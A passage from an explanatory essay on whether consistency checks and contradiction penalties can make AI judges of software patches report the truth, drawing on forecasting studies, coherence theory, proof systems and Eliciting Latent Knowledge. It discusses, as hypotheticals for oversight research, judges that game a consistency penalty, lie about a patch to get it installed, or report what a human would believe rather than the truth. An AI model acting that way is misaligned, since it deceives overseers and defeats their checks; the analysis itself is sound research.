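| And–or | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | $P(A \text{ and } B)$ is at most the smaller of $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, and at least $P(A) + P(B) - 1$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
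| Or | $P(A \text{ or } B)$ is at least the larger of $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$ | 0.20 | −0.11 |
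| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. One possible reason is that lazy answers fail these checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. It fails the conditional check because 50% for A and 50% for B given A imply 25% for both, not 50%.

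Most of the other figures are weak evidence in either direction. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than saying 50% every time, so each correlation rests on fewer than 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with a different prompt. With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 can easily arise by chance. They also compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that doesn't test consistency. Those correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. Much of what the checks detected may therefore have been general ability.

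Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in newer models. They chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. In each prompt, they gave the model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one event, such as a return below −1 standard deviation on the next day. Combining four ranges of return gave 14 such events, and the model answered each one in a fresh session, without access to its other answers. Including variations on this design, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

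The average guaranteed profit ranged roughly 100-fold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

That correlation deserves some caution. Next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable. If they followed a bell curve with the same spread as in the previous 60 days, a judge using only that fact would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The accuracy ranking therefore probably reflects how well the models stated ordinary frequencies much more than it reflects foresight. The ranking is also uncertain, since only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in Brier score, compared with 101 in guaranteed profit. Several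 models also had training data from after the sample period. A model that remembered what a stock did would score well on both measures, which would strengthen the correlation even if the model had no skill at forecasting.

Andrews and Sarkar found that the wording of the question mattered a great deal when they tested GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models. Its guaranteed profit rose when the prompt included a note such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." It rose most when the person asking expressed optimism or mentioned a gut feeling of 70%, and irrelevant details could increase it by a factor of ten. Some additions that looked useful also made the model less consistent, such as naming the company and quoting a headline about it, or giving instructions on how to work out a forecast. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in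 all five repetitions. To compare judges by their contradictions, a company would have to ask all of them in exactly the same words, and even then the ranking might change with different words.

Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt almost eliminated the guaranteed profit. A model given related questions together can make its answers consistent without predicting the stock any more accurately.

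Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and obtained guaranteed profits of between 0.007 and 0.008. Nobody can compute a Brier score for those answers yet. The main attraction of consistency checks is that they can be used before the outcomes are known. The correlation with accuracy matters so much because the company would have to assume that it holds for these questions.

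### Making a forecaster consistent

One reason for the correlation is that more capable models tend to do better at both tasks. Another is that every contradiction contains at least one error, as with yes-or-no answers, so a judge that knew all the true probabilities would pass every check. Andrews cites an experiment in which Chandak and co-authors trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the model contradicted itself less, even though the training didn't target contradictions.

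This doesn't imply that removing contradictions makes a judge more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does with ArbitrageForecaster, a system that corrects another model's answers. It takes a question, writes a related one, such as its negation, and queries the model on both. It then computes the replacement probabilities that the logarithmic bettor would choose and returns the one for the original question. It can repeat the procedure on its own corrected answers.

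The corrected answers can still conflict. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting each of the first two answers against the next one gives about 55% and 65%, which still differ. Repeating the correction helps, but the cost multiplies. Applying all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and doing so four levels deep would cost about 2,500 dollars per question even with a cheap model. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few checks, using GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds:

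| Corrected for | Failures on that check, before and after | Average violation on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43%, 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27%, 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43%, 6% and 27%, 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27%, 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation made the model's answers to a question and its opposite more consistent, but the forecasts became less accurate and the average violation on the conditional check more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. The correction in effect averages the model's answer with the one implied by its answer to the opposite question. If the model handles negated questions badly, averaging adds those errors to the forecast, which may have happened here.

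The paraphrase and expected-evidence corrections made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but greater consistency may not be the reason. The paraphrase correction averages several answers to the same question, which often reduces random error. The expected-evidence correction uses the model's answer about another event that might bear on the question, which may bring in more relevant information. It removed the fewest failures on its own check but had the best Brier score of the four. Paleka and colleagues concluded that correcting for one check did not reliably improve accuracy or performance on other checks.

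They also warned that a model trained to be consistent could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people start to reward it. The forecasters in the correlation studies were not rewarded for passing the consistency checks, so their contradictions were a by-product of how they forecast. A judge that loses points for contradictions, as a model trained on consistency would, has easier ways to avoid them than learning about patches. It can give every patch the same probability, or keep a record of its answers and adjust each new one to fit.

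### Weighting people by their consistency

Psychologists and decision analysts have studied the same question in people. Early studies by Wright and co-authors found no reliable link between consistency and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that those studies were too small to detect a link, and that their measure of consistency let opposite errors cancel out. In later research, superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large forecasting tournament, were also more consistent than other forecasters.

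If consistent people tend to know more, a company that combines several people's opinions can give their opinions more weight. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) was an early paper on combining forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) described a method that made the combined forecasts consistent and gave more weight to judges who seemed more credible. In a test on nearly half a million probabilities from about 16,000 people about events in the 2008 US presidential election, the weighting improved accuracy significantly.

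*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and co-authors, 2013) reports a more controlled test, and Collins and colleagues later reanalysed the data. Fifty-eight psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. One topic's statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or other of them was. Collins and colleagues measured how far each student's answers were from the nearest consistent set, in which the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to the probability for "one or other". They replaced each student's answers with that set, so that any further gain would come from the weighting alone. They then averaged the corrected answers, giving more weight to students who had needed less correction.

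The weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. This was the best result from many combinations of group size and weighting formula, and that combination gave nearly all the weight to the most consistent students on each topic. Milder formulas reduced the error less but beat the plain average more reliably.

Weighting worked much better when students went through the other topics before returning to the same one than when they rated all the statements on one topic in a row. Collins and colleagues explain that a student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers without trying, even 60 questions apart, while a student who is guessing would have to remember the earlier numbers. When the statements come together, anyone who understands that the numbers should add up can make them do so, and consistency no longer identifies those who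 know the answer.

This also explains why consistency on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their consistency on the other 59 topics, the gains were small and uneven in the spaced group and nearly absent in the other. Students' consistency about the moon landing reflected their knowledge of that topic rather than their judgement in general. So the company would do better to look at a judge's contradictions about each patch than to rank its judges by their totals.

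Some mistaken judges will pass a consistency test whatever order the questions are asked in. A student who is certain that Aldrin was the first to walk on the moon gives Armstrong 0%, Aldrin 100% and "one or other" 100%. These answers are consistent, so a scheme that weights judges by consistency will give that student as much weight as one who is right. Collins and colleagues found that heavy weighting occasionally did serious damage for this reason.

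Spacing questions apart works on students because they forget their earlier answers. Much the same applies to a language model that answers each question in a fresh session, but not to a model that can consult its earlier answers or a person who takes notes.

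## Why a penalty for contradictions cannot by itself reward truth

A model that can consult its earlier answers can keep them consistent, and a penalty for contradictions gives it a reason to. Andrews proposes such a penalty for training language models. A developer writes sets of related questions, collects the model's answers and deducts points in proportion to the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them, without finding out which answers were right. He intends the penalty to supplement other training signals, because the beliefs behind a consistent set of answers "could be arbitrary".

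First, the penalty depends only on one judge's answers. Let $a$ be the judge's list of answers and $C(a)$ the penalty for it. To compute $C(a)$, the company needs to know how its questions are related, for example that a patch cannot be both safe and unsafe. These relations are the same whichever patches have flaws.

It follows that neither the facts nor the judge's beliefs affect which answers score best. Under the Brier score, a judge's best report changes whenever its belief $p$ does. The expected contradiction penalty is

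$$\mathbb{E}_p[C(a)] = C(a) \quad \text{for every belief } p,$$

so the belief has dropped out. If the judge discovers a flaw in patch 12, every list of answers it could give still carries the same penalty as before, and the penalty gives it no reason to change its report.

Every consistent list of answers has a penalty of zero, whether or not it is true. The penalty therefore gives a judge no reason to prefer the true list to a consistent false one. For a judge whose beliefs are consistent, the penalty is technically proper, since no report does better than the honest one, but a scheme that gives every report a score of zero is proper in the same sense.

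Changing the formula won't solve the problem if the score still depends only on the answers. The company could add a bonus for confident answers or favour some consistent lists over others, but the same lists would score highest whichever patches have flaws. Philosophers have long raised a similar difficulty for coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes it as the alternative systems objection: for any coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it.

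### Three judges with nothing to fear

A judge that answers 50% to every question is consistent about "safe" and "unsafe", because the two probabilities add up to 100%. It contradicts itself when the company asks about three exclusive possibilities, such as that a patch is safe, has a minor flaw or has a serious flaw, because its probabilities then add up to 150%. A bettor can sell it a third of a $1 ticket on each possibility, collect 50 cents, pay out 33 and keep 17.

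The judge can fix this without learning anything about patches. It can calculate every answer as if a coin toss decided whether each patch is safe and a second toss decided whether a flaw is serious. It would then give 50%, 25% and 25% for the three possibilities, and 25% for two particular patches both being safe. These answers fit a single probability distribution, so no further question about the patches can produce a contradiction. The judge's Brier loss would be 0.25 per patch, worse than the 0.16 of a judge that knows only the base rate.

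A dogmatist is certain of one invented story, like the forecaster that expected every stock to rise by 150%. Suppose it decides that patches 1 to 20 are all flawed because a careless contractor wrote them, and that the other 80 are safe. It then answers every question with 100% or 0%. The story is possible, so all its answers could be true together. If the 20 real flaws are spread at random, then on average the dogmatist will be right about 68 patches, but it will call 80% of the safe patches and 80% of the flawed ones safe, so its truth-tracking score will be zero.

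A more thorough test of the same answers wouldn't help. As Andrews points out, if a judge's answers pass the full betting test, no other test of those answers can show that they violate the laws of probability. The test also applies only to what the judge reports, and Andrews and Sarkar note that a model's responses may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

The last judge knows the status of every patch and says the opposite. On the 200 questions about single patches, it never contradicts itself and never gives a correct answer. Questions that combine patches limit it slightly, because it can't reverse every answer and stay consistent. If patch 1 is safe and patch 2 has a flaw, the true answer to "Are both safe?" is no. A judge that reversed all three answers would claim that patch 1 is unsafe and that both patches are safe. To avoid this contradiction, it must reverse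 only its answers about single patches and derive the rest from them, so it correctly answers no to "Are both safe?"

So the penalty for contradictions can push even a judge that is trying to be wrong into a few correct answers. The clearest cases are questions that logic settles, such as "Is patch 12 either safe or not safe?" This could matter in mathematics, where the answers to difficult questions may follow from accepted axioms, but someone still has to find the contradiction. The company usually can't work out from the judge's other answers whether a particular patch has a flaw.

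### Honest answers that conflict

A contradiction penalty can lower an honest judge's score, because an honest judge is rarely correct about everything and its honest answers can conflict. A fully correct set of yes-or-no answers would avoid the penalty, since true statements never contradict each other.

The philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of the statements are surely wrong. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because if every statement in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

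The same thing can happen to a judge of patches. Suppose it has called 80 patches safe, giving each a 95% chance of being safe and treating its errors as independent. The company then asks whether any of the 80 has a flaw. By the judge's estimate, the chance that all 80 are safe is $0.95^{80}$, or about 1.7%. The honest answer is yes, but that contradicts the other 80 answers taken together. To avoid the penalty, the judge can say no, which by its estimate is 98% likely to be false, or refuse to call any patch safe. Either way the company loses a useful warning, since the judge's estimates imply that about four of the 80 patches have flaws.

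Adding the penalty can even stop a scheme from rewarding honesty when it did so before. Suppose a correct answer to the last question earns one point if the company finds out the truth, which it does one time in ten. "Yes" then earns 0.098 points on average and "no" earns 0.002. A contradiction penalty of 0.1 points is enough to make "no" score higher.

The company can avoid this conflict by asking for probabilities. A judge can consistently give each patch a 95% probability of being safe and give a 98% probability that at least one has a flaw. But a judge with limited time may still honestly report probabilities that conflict. Suppose it reads the code carefully and gives a 70% probability that a patch is safe, then later takes a quick glance and gives a 50% probability that the same patch is unsafe. The sensible correction is to keep the 70% and change the 50% to 30%. The judge would avoid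 the penalty just as well by lowering the 70% to 50%, or by reporting 0% for safe and 100% for unsafe.

### The dominance theorem

Someone who accepts all this might still object that contradictions make a judge less accurate than it could be, and that we can prove this without knowing any of the facts. If so, the penalty is connected to truth.

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have held others that were more accurate whatever the facts turned out to be. He counts a degree of belief as more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a true statement or to 0 for a false one. The usual argument for consistent probabilities is that a bettor can take money from anyone whose probabilities conflict. Joyce argues from accuracy instead, quoting a 1979 reply by Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara that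 losing money has no bearing on whether one's beliefs are true.

The judge that reports 60% safe and 60% unsafe shows how this works. Its summed Brier loss over the two questions is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, whether or not the patch is safe. If it changes both reports to 50%, its loss is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$ in either case. In general, for reports $p$ and $q$ on a statement and its opposite, the closest consistent report on the statement is

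$$p^* = \frac{p + (1-q)}{2},$$

the average of what the judge said and what its other answer implies. Joyce's own example starts from 60% and 20%, which become 70% and 30%. A person who had to pay the average Brier loss out of a dollar would save a cent by making that change, whatever happened.

De Finetti proved the theorem for squared errors like these. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves it for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule when the total loss is the sum of the scores on the separate questions. Under any such rule, for every inconsistent forecast, some consistent forecast has a lower total loss in every possible case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules that don't simply add up separate scores.

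The proof uses the same convex shape as de Finetti's theorem about bets, which is made up of the consistent lists and has the possible outcomes at its corners. Let $f$ be an inconsistent list and $g$ the nearest point of the shape. Because the shape is convex, every corner $y$ satisfies

$$|y - g|^2 \;\le\; |y - f|^2 - |g - f|^2.$$

A list's total Brier loss is its squared distance from the corner that turns out to be true. Moving from $f$ to $g$ therefore reduces the loss by at least $|g-f|^2$, whichever corner is true. For the move from 60/60 to 50/50, this minimum is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, which is the reduction found above. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with the gap between a convex curve and its tangent, and a similar inequality holds.

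The guarantee applies to the total loss, not to the loss on each answer. If the patch is safe, moving to 50/50 raises the loss on the first question from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowers it on the second from 0.36 to 0.25. This helps explain how ArbitrageForecaster could make a model's answers less accurate when it corrected them for consistency. Its tests measured accuracy only on the original questions, not on their negations.

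More importantly, the theorem shows that some consistent forecasts score better than a contradictory one, not that all of them do. Of the consistent reports on this patch, only those between about 49% and 51% safe have a lower loss than 60/60 both when the patch is safe and when it isn't. A judge could also remove the contradiction by reporting 100% safe and 0% unsafe. It would then lose nothing if the patch is safe but 2 if it isn't, nearly four times its loss from reporting 60/60.

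An example from Predd and colleagues shows the same thing with three possible cases. Adapted to patches, it has a judge give a 95% probability that a patch has a serious flaw but only 55% that it has any flaw. This is inconsistent, because every serious flaw is a flaw. The table compares the total Brier loss of the judge's forecast with the losses of two consistent forecasts, first the one from their example and then the one nearest to the judge's.

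| What turns out to be true | 95% serious, 55% any | 60% serious, 90% any | 75% serious, 75% any |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch has a serious flaw | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| It has only a minor flaw | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| It has no flaw | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both consistent forecasts beat the inconsistent one in every row, but which of the two is better depends on the patch. Predd and colleagues prove that, given any two different consistent forecasts, each has a lower loss than the other in at least one possible case. A judge that is already consistent can therefore improve its forecast only by learning something about the patch or by risking a higher loss.

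The theorem is useful to a judge that expects someone to score its forecasts against the facts, or that simply wants accurate beliefs, as the people in Joyce's argument do. A judge that faces only the contradiction penalty has no reason to choose 50/50 over 100/0, because both reduce that penalty to zero and the judge is not scored on Brier loss. The company could set the penalty equal to $|g-f|^2$, which is the part of the Brier loss that the judge could certainly have avoided. In the 60/60 example that is 0.02 out of 0.52, and reducing the other 0.50 takes knowledge of the patch.

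### Agreement among witnesses

Another objection comes from everyday experience. If several people who barely know each other tell the same detailed story, we tend to believe it, even if we wouldn't trust any of them alone. The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why in 1946. Their agreement is very unlikely unless they are telling the truth, because each false witness could have told any of a huge number of other stories.

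By Lewis's reasoning, agreement between two unreliable judges can be strong evidence. Suppose a program of 1,000 lines contains one flawed line, and two judges independently name the line they suspect. Each is right 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other lines at random. Both name the flawed line in 1% of cases, and both name the same wrong line in only about 0.08%, so when they agree, they are right about 92.5% of the time. But if both judges choose blindly among all 1,000 lines, the line they agree on has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed as any other.

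Lewis thought that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, denied this in 1985 and held that agreement could establish the truth as long as the witnesses were independent. Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on coherentism, gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof is short. Let $A$ be a claim and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that it is true. If the reports depend on each other only through the fact they describe, Bayes's theorem gives

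$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{\Pr(\text{not } A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{\Pr(E_1 \mid A)}{\Pr(E_1 \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{\Pr(E_2 \mid A)}{\Pr(E_2 \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

A report that, taken alone, gives no evidence about $A$ is equally likely whether $A$ is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds of $A$ by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged.

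Slightly informative reports add up if they are independent. Suppose five independent judges are each 1.5 times as likely to say "unsafe" about a flawed patch as about a safe one. If all five say it, the probability of a flaw rises from 20% to about 65%. If four of them copied the first, it rises only to 27%. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe coherence as something that increases our confidence in a set of claims, other things being equal, when the claims come from independent and partially reliable sources.

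Even with such sources, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, ask whether one could rank sets of claims by coherence so that a higher rank always gave more reason for belief, other things being equal, and they conclude that no such ranking exists. To see the difficulty, take three reviewers who each make one claim about a patch. Let $a_k$ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly $k$ of the three claims are false, and suppose that a reviewer is $x$ times as likely to make a claim if it is false as if it is true. After all three have reported, the probability that every claim is true is

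$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + a_3 x^3}.$$

The table applies this formula to two invented sets of claims. Before the reports, each set has a 10% chance of being entirely true.

| | Chance of one, two or three false claims | All true, if $x = 1/2$ | All true, if $x = 1/10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 30%, 0%, 60% | 31% | 77% |
| Second set | 20%, 50%, 20% | 29% | 80% |

The first set is more likely to be entirely true if the reviewers are weak, and the second if they are good. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims must rank the sets the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in one. Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 from a simpler case, in which two witnesses make exactly the same claim.

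Some philosophers have defended weaker links between coherence and truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all established measures of coherence, more coherent sets were usually more probable. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* suggests that coherence may instead be evidence that the sources are reliable, although Stefan Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this in general. These results make it reasonable to treat agreement as evidence if the sources meet the conditions.

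A single judge under a contradiction penalty doesn't meet these conditions. Its 200 answers all come from one source, so a mistaken belief about a patch affects every answer about that patch. The penalty also gives the judge a reason to make its answers agree whether or not they are true. Lewis's inference works because agreement would be surprising if the witnesses were wrong. If witnesses can talk beforehand and lose money whenever their stories differ, they are likely to agree even when they are wrong.

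### Two ways around the argument

The argument no longer applies if any part of the score varies with the facts. Even a small reward breaks the tie between consistent lists, whether it depends on random audits, later outcomes or the reports of other judges who have examined the same patches. But if the reward is small and the penalty is large, the judge will choose the consistent list it expects to score highest, which may not be the honest one, as with the 80 patches above.

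A difference in effort could also favour true answers. So far we have assumed that the judge cares only about points and finds every list of answers equally easy to produce. But someone who saw a road accident can answer questions about it from memory, while a liar has to invent details and remember them. If the questions are numerous and hard to predict, telling the truth may be the easiest way to stay consistent.

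With patches, a false answer often takes less effort than a true one. A judge has to read the code to know which patches are safe, but it can say that every patch is safe without reading or remembering anything. The truth therefore has to take less effort than the simplest false story that would survive the company's questions, not just less than an elaborate lie.

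## Conditions under which consistency checks expose false answers

A contradiction penalty treats a true list of answers and a consistent false one the same, but it can rule out nearly all other lists. The penalty becomes useful if a known answer eliminates the false list, or if a false story is too hard to keep consistent.

### One audit for ten patches

Suppose ten of the company's patches pass user input to the same routine, which should strip out malicious commands, and nothing else in them can go wrong. Then the patches are all safe if the routine works and all unsafe if it doesn't. A judge can label ten patches "safe" or "unsafe" in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, but only two are consistent, which are to call every patch safe or every patch unsafe. The penalty gives both the same score, but an audit of any one patch shows which is true.

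Now suppose the routine is broken and the judge knows it, but wants the company to install patch 7. The engineers will audit one of the ten patches, and the judge can't predict which. Without a contradiction penalty, the judge can lie about patch 7 alone, and the audit will catch it one time in ten. With a large enough penalty, the judge has to lie about all ten patches, so the same single audit is certain to catch it. The penalty helps less if the judge profits from every lie, because lying about all ten then multiplies its profit by ten as well as its risk.

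The number of audits the company needs depends on how much the answer to one question limits the answers to the others. If $k$ lists are consistent, finding the true one can take at least $\log_2 k$ yes-or-no audits. That means 100 audits for 100 unrelated patches, but only ten if the patches fall into ten groups like this one.

The company has to be right about both the link and the audit. If patch 4 uses a newer, working version of the routine, the true list breaks the company's rule and an honest judge loses points for giving it. If the engineers misread the one patch they audit, they will accept the false answer for all ten.

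Links between questions can also help when a judge is honest but unreliable. Suppose it examines the ten patches separately and has a 70% chance of being right about each, with independent errors. If the company takes the majority answer and breaks ties with a coin toss, it will be right about 90% of the time. But making the answers agree strengthens whichever tendency the judge already had, so if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 10% of the time.

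### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test in 1990 that shows exactly how much consistency can establish and where known answers have to take over. It concerns a program that takes a string of $n$ zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. We add two strings digit by digit, with $1 + 1 = 0$. A function $f$ is *linear* if

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) \quad \text{for all strings } x \text{ and } y.$$

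The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random, runs the program on $x$, $y$ and $x+y$, and checks whether the three answers satisfy the equation. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to do this.

A program that computes a linear function always passes. Suppose instead that the program differs from the nearest linear function on a fraction $\delta$ of all strings. Mihir Bellare and co-authors proved in 1996 that it then fails each check with probability at least $\delta$. For each linear function $a$, let $c_a$ be the share of strings on which the program agrees with $a$ minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the largest of them is $1 - 2\delta$. The chance of passing a check works out as

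$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \sum_a c_a^3 \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \max_a c_a \;=\; 1 - \delta,$$

because the sum of the cubes is at most the largest $c_a$ times the sum of the squares. A program that is off on 10% of strings therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of passing 50 checks. Those checks take 150 runs of the program, even if the strings have 100 digits and there are $2^{100}$ of them.

A few random checks can establish that a program matches some linear function on nearly every input, but they can't show which linear function it is. There are $2^{100}$ linear functions on strings of 100 bits, and one of them returns 0 for every string, so a program that always prints 0 passes every check.

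The company needs only a few known values to detect a program that computes the wrong linear function, because any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. Such a program has a 50% chance of getting one random string wrong, and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all of twenty random strings right. Working out the right function from scratch takes 100 known values, one for each string that contains a single 1. The rest can be found by addition.

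The same structure allows a tester to repair occasional errors. To find the right value for a string $x$, the tester picks a random string $r$ and adds the program's answers for $r$ and $x + r$. Each of these two strings is random on its own, so if the program errs on 10% of strings, the sum is wrong at most 20% of the time. The majority of 15 such attempts is wrong at most about 0.4% of the time. ArbitrageForecaster had no such guarantee, because nothing ensured that a model's answer to a related question was usually right. The repair also moves the program towards the nearest linear function, so it doesn't help if that function is the wrong one.

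### Prices that learn from theorems

Known answers can also arrive one at a time. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and co-authors described *logical induction*, which treats mathematical statements as if people could trade shares in them. Each share pays one dollar if its statement is true, and each day an algorithm sets the share's price between 0 and 1 dollar. Meanwhile, another program publishes a growing list of proved theorems.

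Checking such prices for every possible contradiction would take far too long, so Garrabrant and co-authors require only that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can *exploit* the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome that the theorems published so far still allow. They prove that an algorithm can produce prices that meet this requirement. They also prove that if a fast program can generate a series of provable statements, the market's prices for those statements approach a dollar, often long before their proofs appear.

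The theorems connect the prices to the truth. If the market kept overpricing a recognisable type of false statement, a trader could sell shares in those statements and profit each time a proof refuted one. Without new theorems, the market would never lose money on prices that fit a consistent but false story.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, with no deadline for any particular statement. The market also settles on prices for statements that can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and no theorem will ever correct those prices. The algorithm is much too slow to use. But it shows that a steady supply of proofs can constrain answers to unsettled questions, as long as those questions resemble ones that proofs will settle later.

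### Questioning judges separately

The linearity test assumes that a program's answer for $x + y$ doesn't depend on its answers for $x$ and $y$. A judge that remembers its answers could make its third answer fit the first two. One way to prevent this is to put related questions to two judges who can't communicate.

An ancient example of a consistency check appears in the Book of Daniel, where two elders claim to have seen a woman called Susanna with a lover in a garden. Daniel questions them separately and asks each which tree the couple were under. The elders had agreed on the accusation but not on this detail, so one names a mastic tree and the other an oak.

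Suppose an examiner asks two witnesses five such questions, each with four plausible answers. Liars who have prepared none of them and guess independently will agree on all five about 0.1% of the time. But if honest witnesses each remember a detail correctly 90% of the time, two of them will agree on all five only about 35% of the time. An examiner who requires at least three matches will believe 95% of honest pairs and 10% of lying ones. More questions would separate the two groups better, provided the liars hadn't prepared for them.

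Liars who prepare thoroughly can still fail if their story can't be true. The earlier claim that, of three patches, exactly one in each pair is safe is impossible in this way. If an examiner asks a single judge about any two of the patches, the judge can always call one safe and the other unsafe.

The examiner puts two judges who both vouch for this story in separate rooms and asks each about one of the three patches, picked at random. Their answers should match if they get the same patch and differ otherwise. Neither judge knows which patch the other got, so their best strategy is to agree beforehand on an answer for each patch. There are nine equally likely pairs of questions, and no plan passes on more than seven. For example, if both judges call patches 1 and 2 safe and patch 3 unsafe, they fail whenever one gets patch 1 and the other gets patch 2. Their chance of passing 20 rounds is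 at most $(7/9)^{20}$, or about 0.7%.

Computer scientists call a more general version of this a *two-prover interactive proof*. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced the idea in 1988. A verifier with limited computing power questions two provers, which may have unlimited computing power and may plan together beforehand. The provers can convince the verifier of a true statement, but no strategy gives them more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

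László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that this works for a very large class of statements, including some whose shortest known proofs are exponentially longer than the statements. The verifier asks about a few random places in such a proof instead of reading it, and uses a test related to the linearity test to check that the answers come from a single underlying object. With only one prover, such a verifier can handle only problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, which most experts believe is a smaller class.

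These theorems make three demanding assumptions. The provers must not communicate once the questions start, the verifier's random choices must stay secret, and the statement must be precise enough for the verifier to check individual steps by itself. The last assumption links consistency to truth, because a false mathematical statement has no valid proof for the provers to agree on.

In principle, two provers could convince a company that no input of up to 1,000 characters makes a program crash within a minute. "Patch 12 is safe" is usually not a statement they could prove this way, because whether a patch is safe in the ordinary sense depends on how people will use the software. Two judges can agree on a false but possible story about that use and never contradict each other.

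Language models are easy to separate, because a company can open two fresh sessions that share no messages. This stops the sessions from adjusting their answers to each other. But if both run the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which a consistency check can miss.

### When lying takes more work

Even a single judge with a perfect memory might find honesty the easiest way to stay consistent. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center examine whether a developer could use this to train an AI system to say what it knows.

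They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* forecasts what the cameras will show, and its *reporter* has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's model implies about the diamond, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing fake screen in front of the camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is safe. Friedl and colleagues' code reviewer posed the same problem when it learned to say what the engineer would say.

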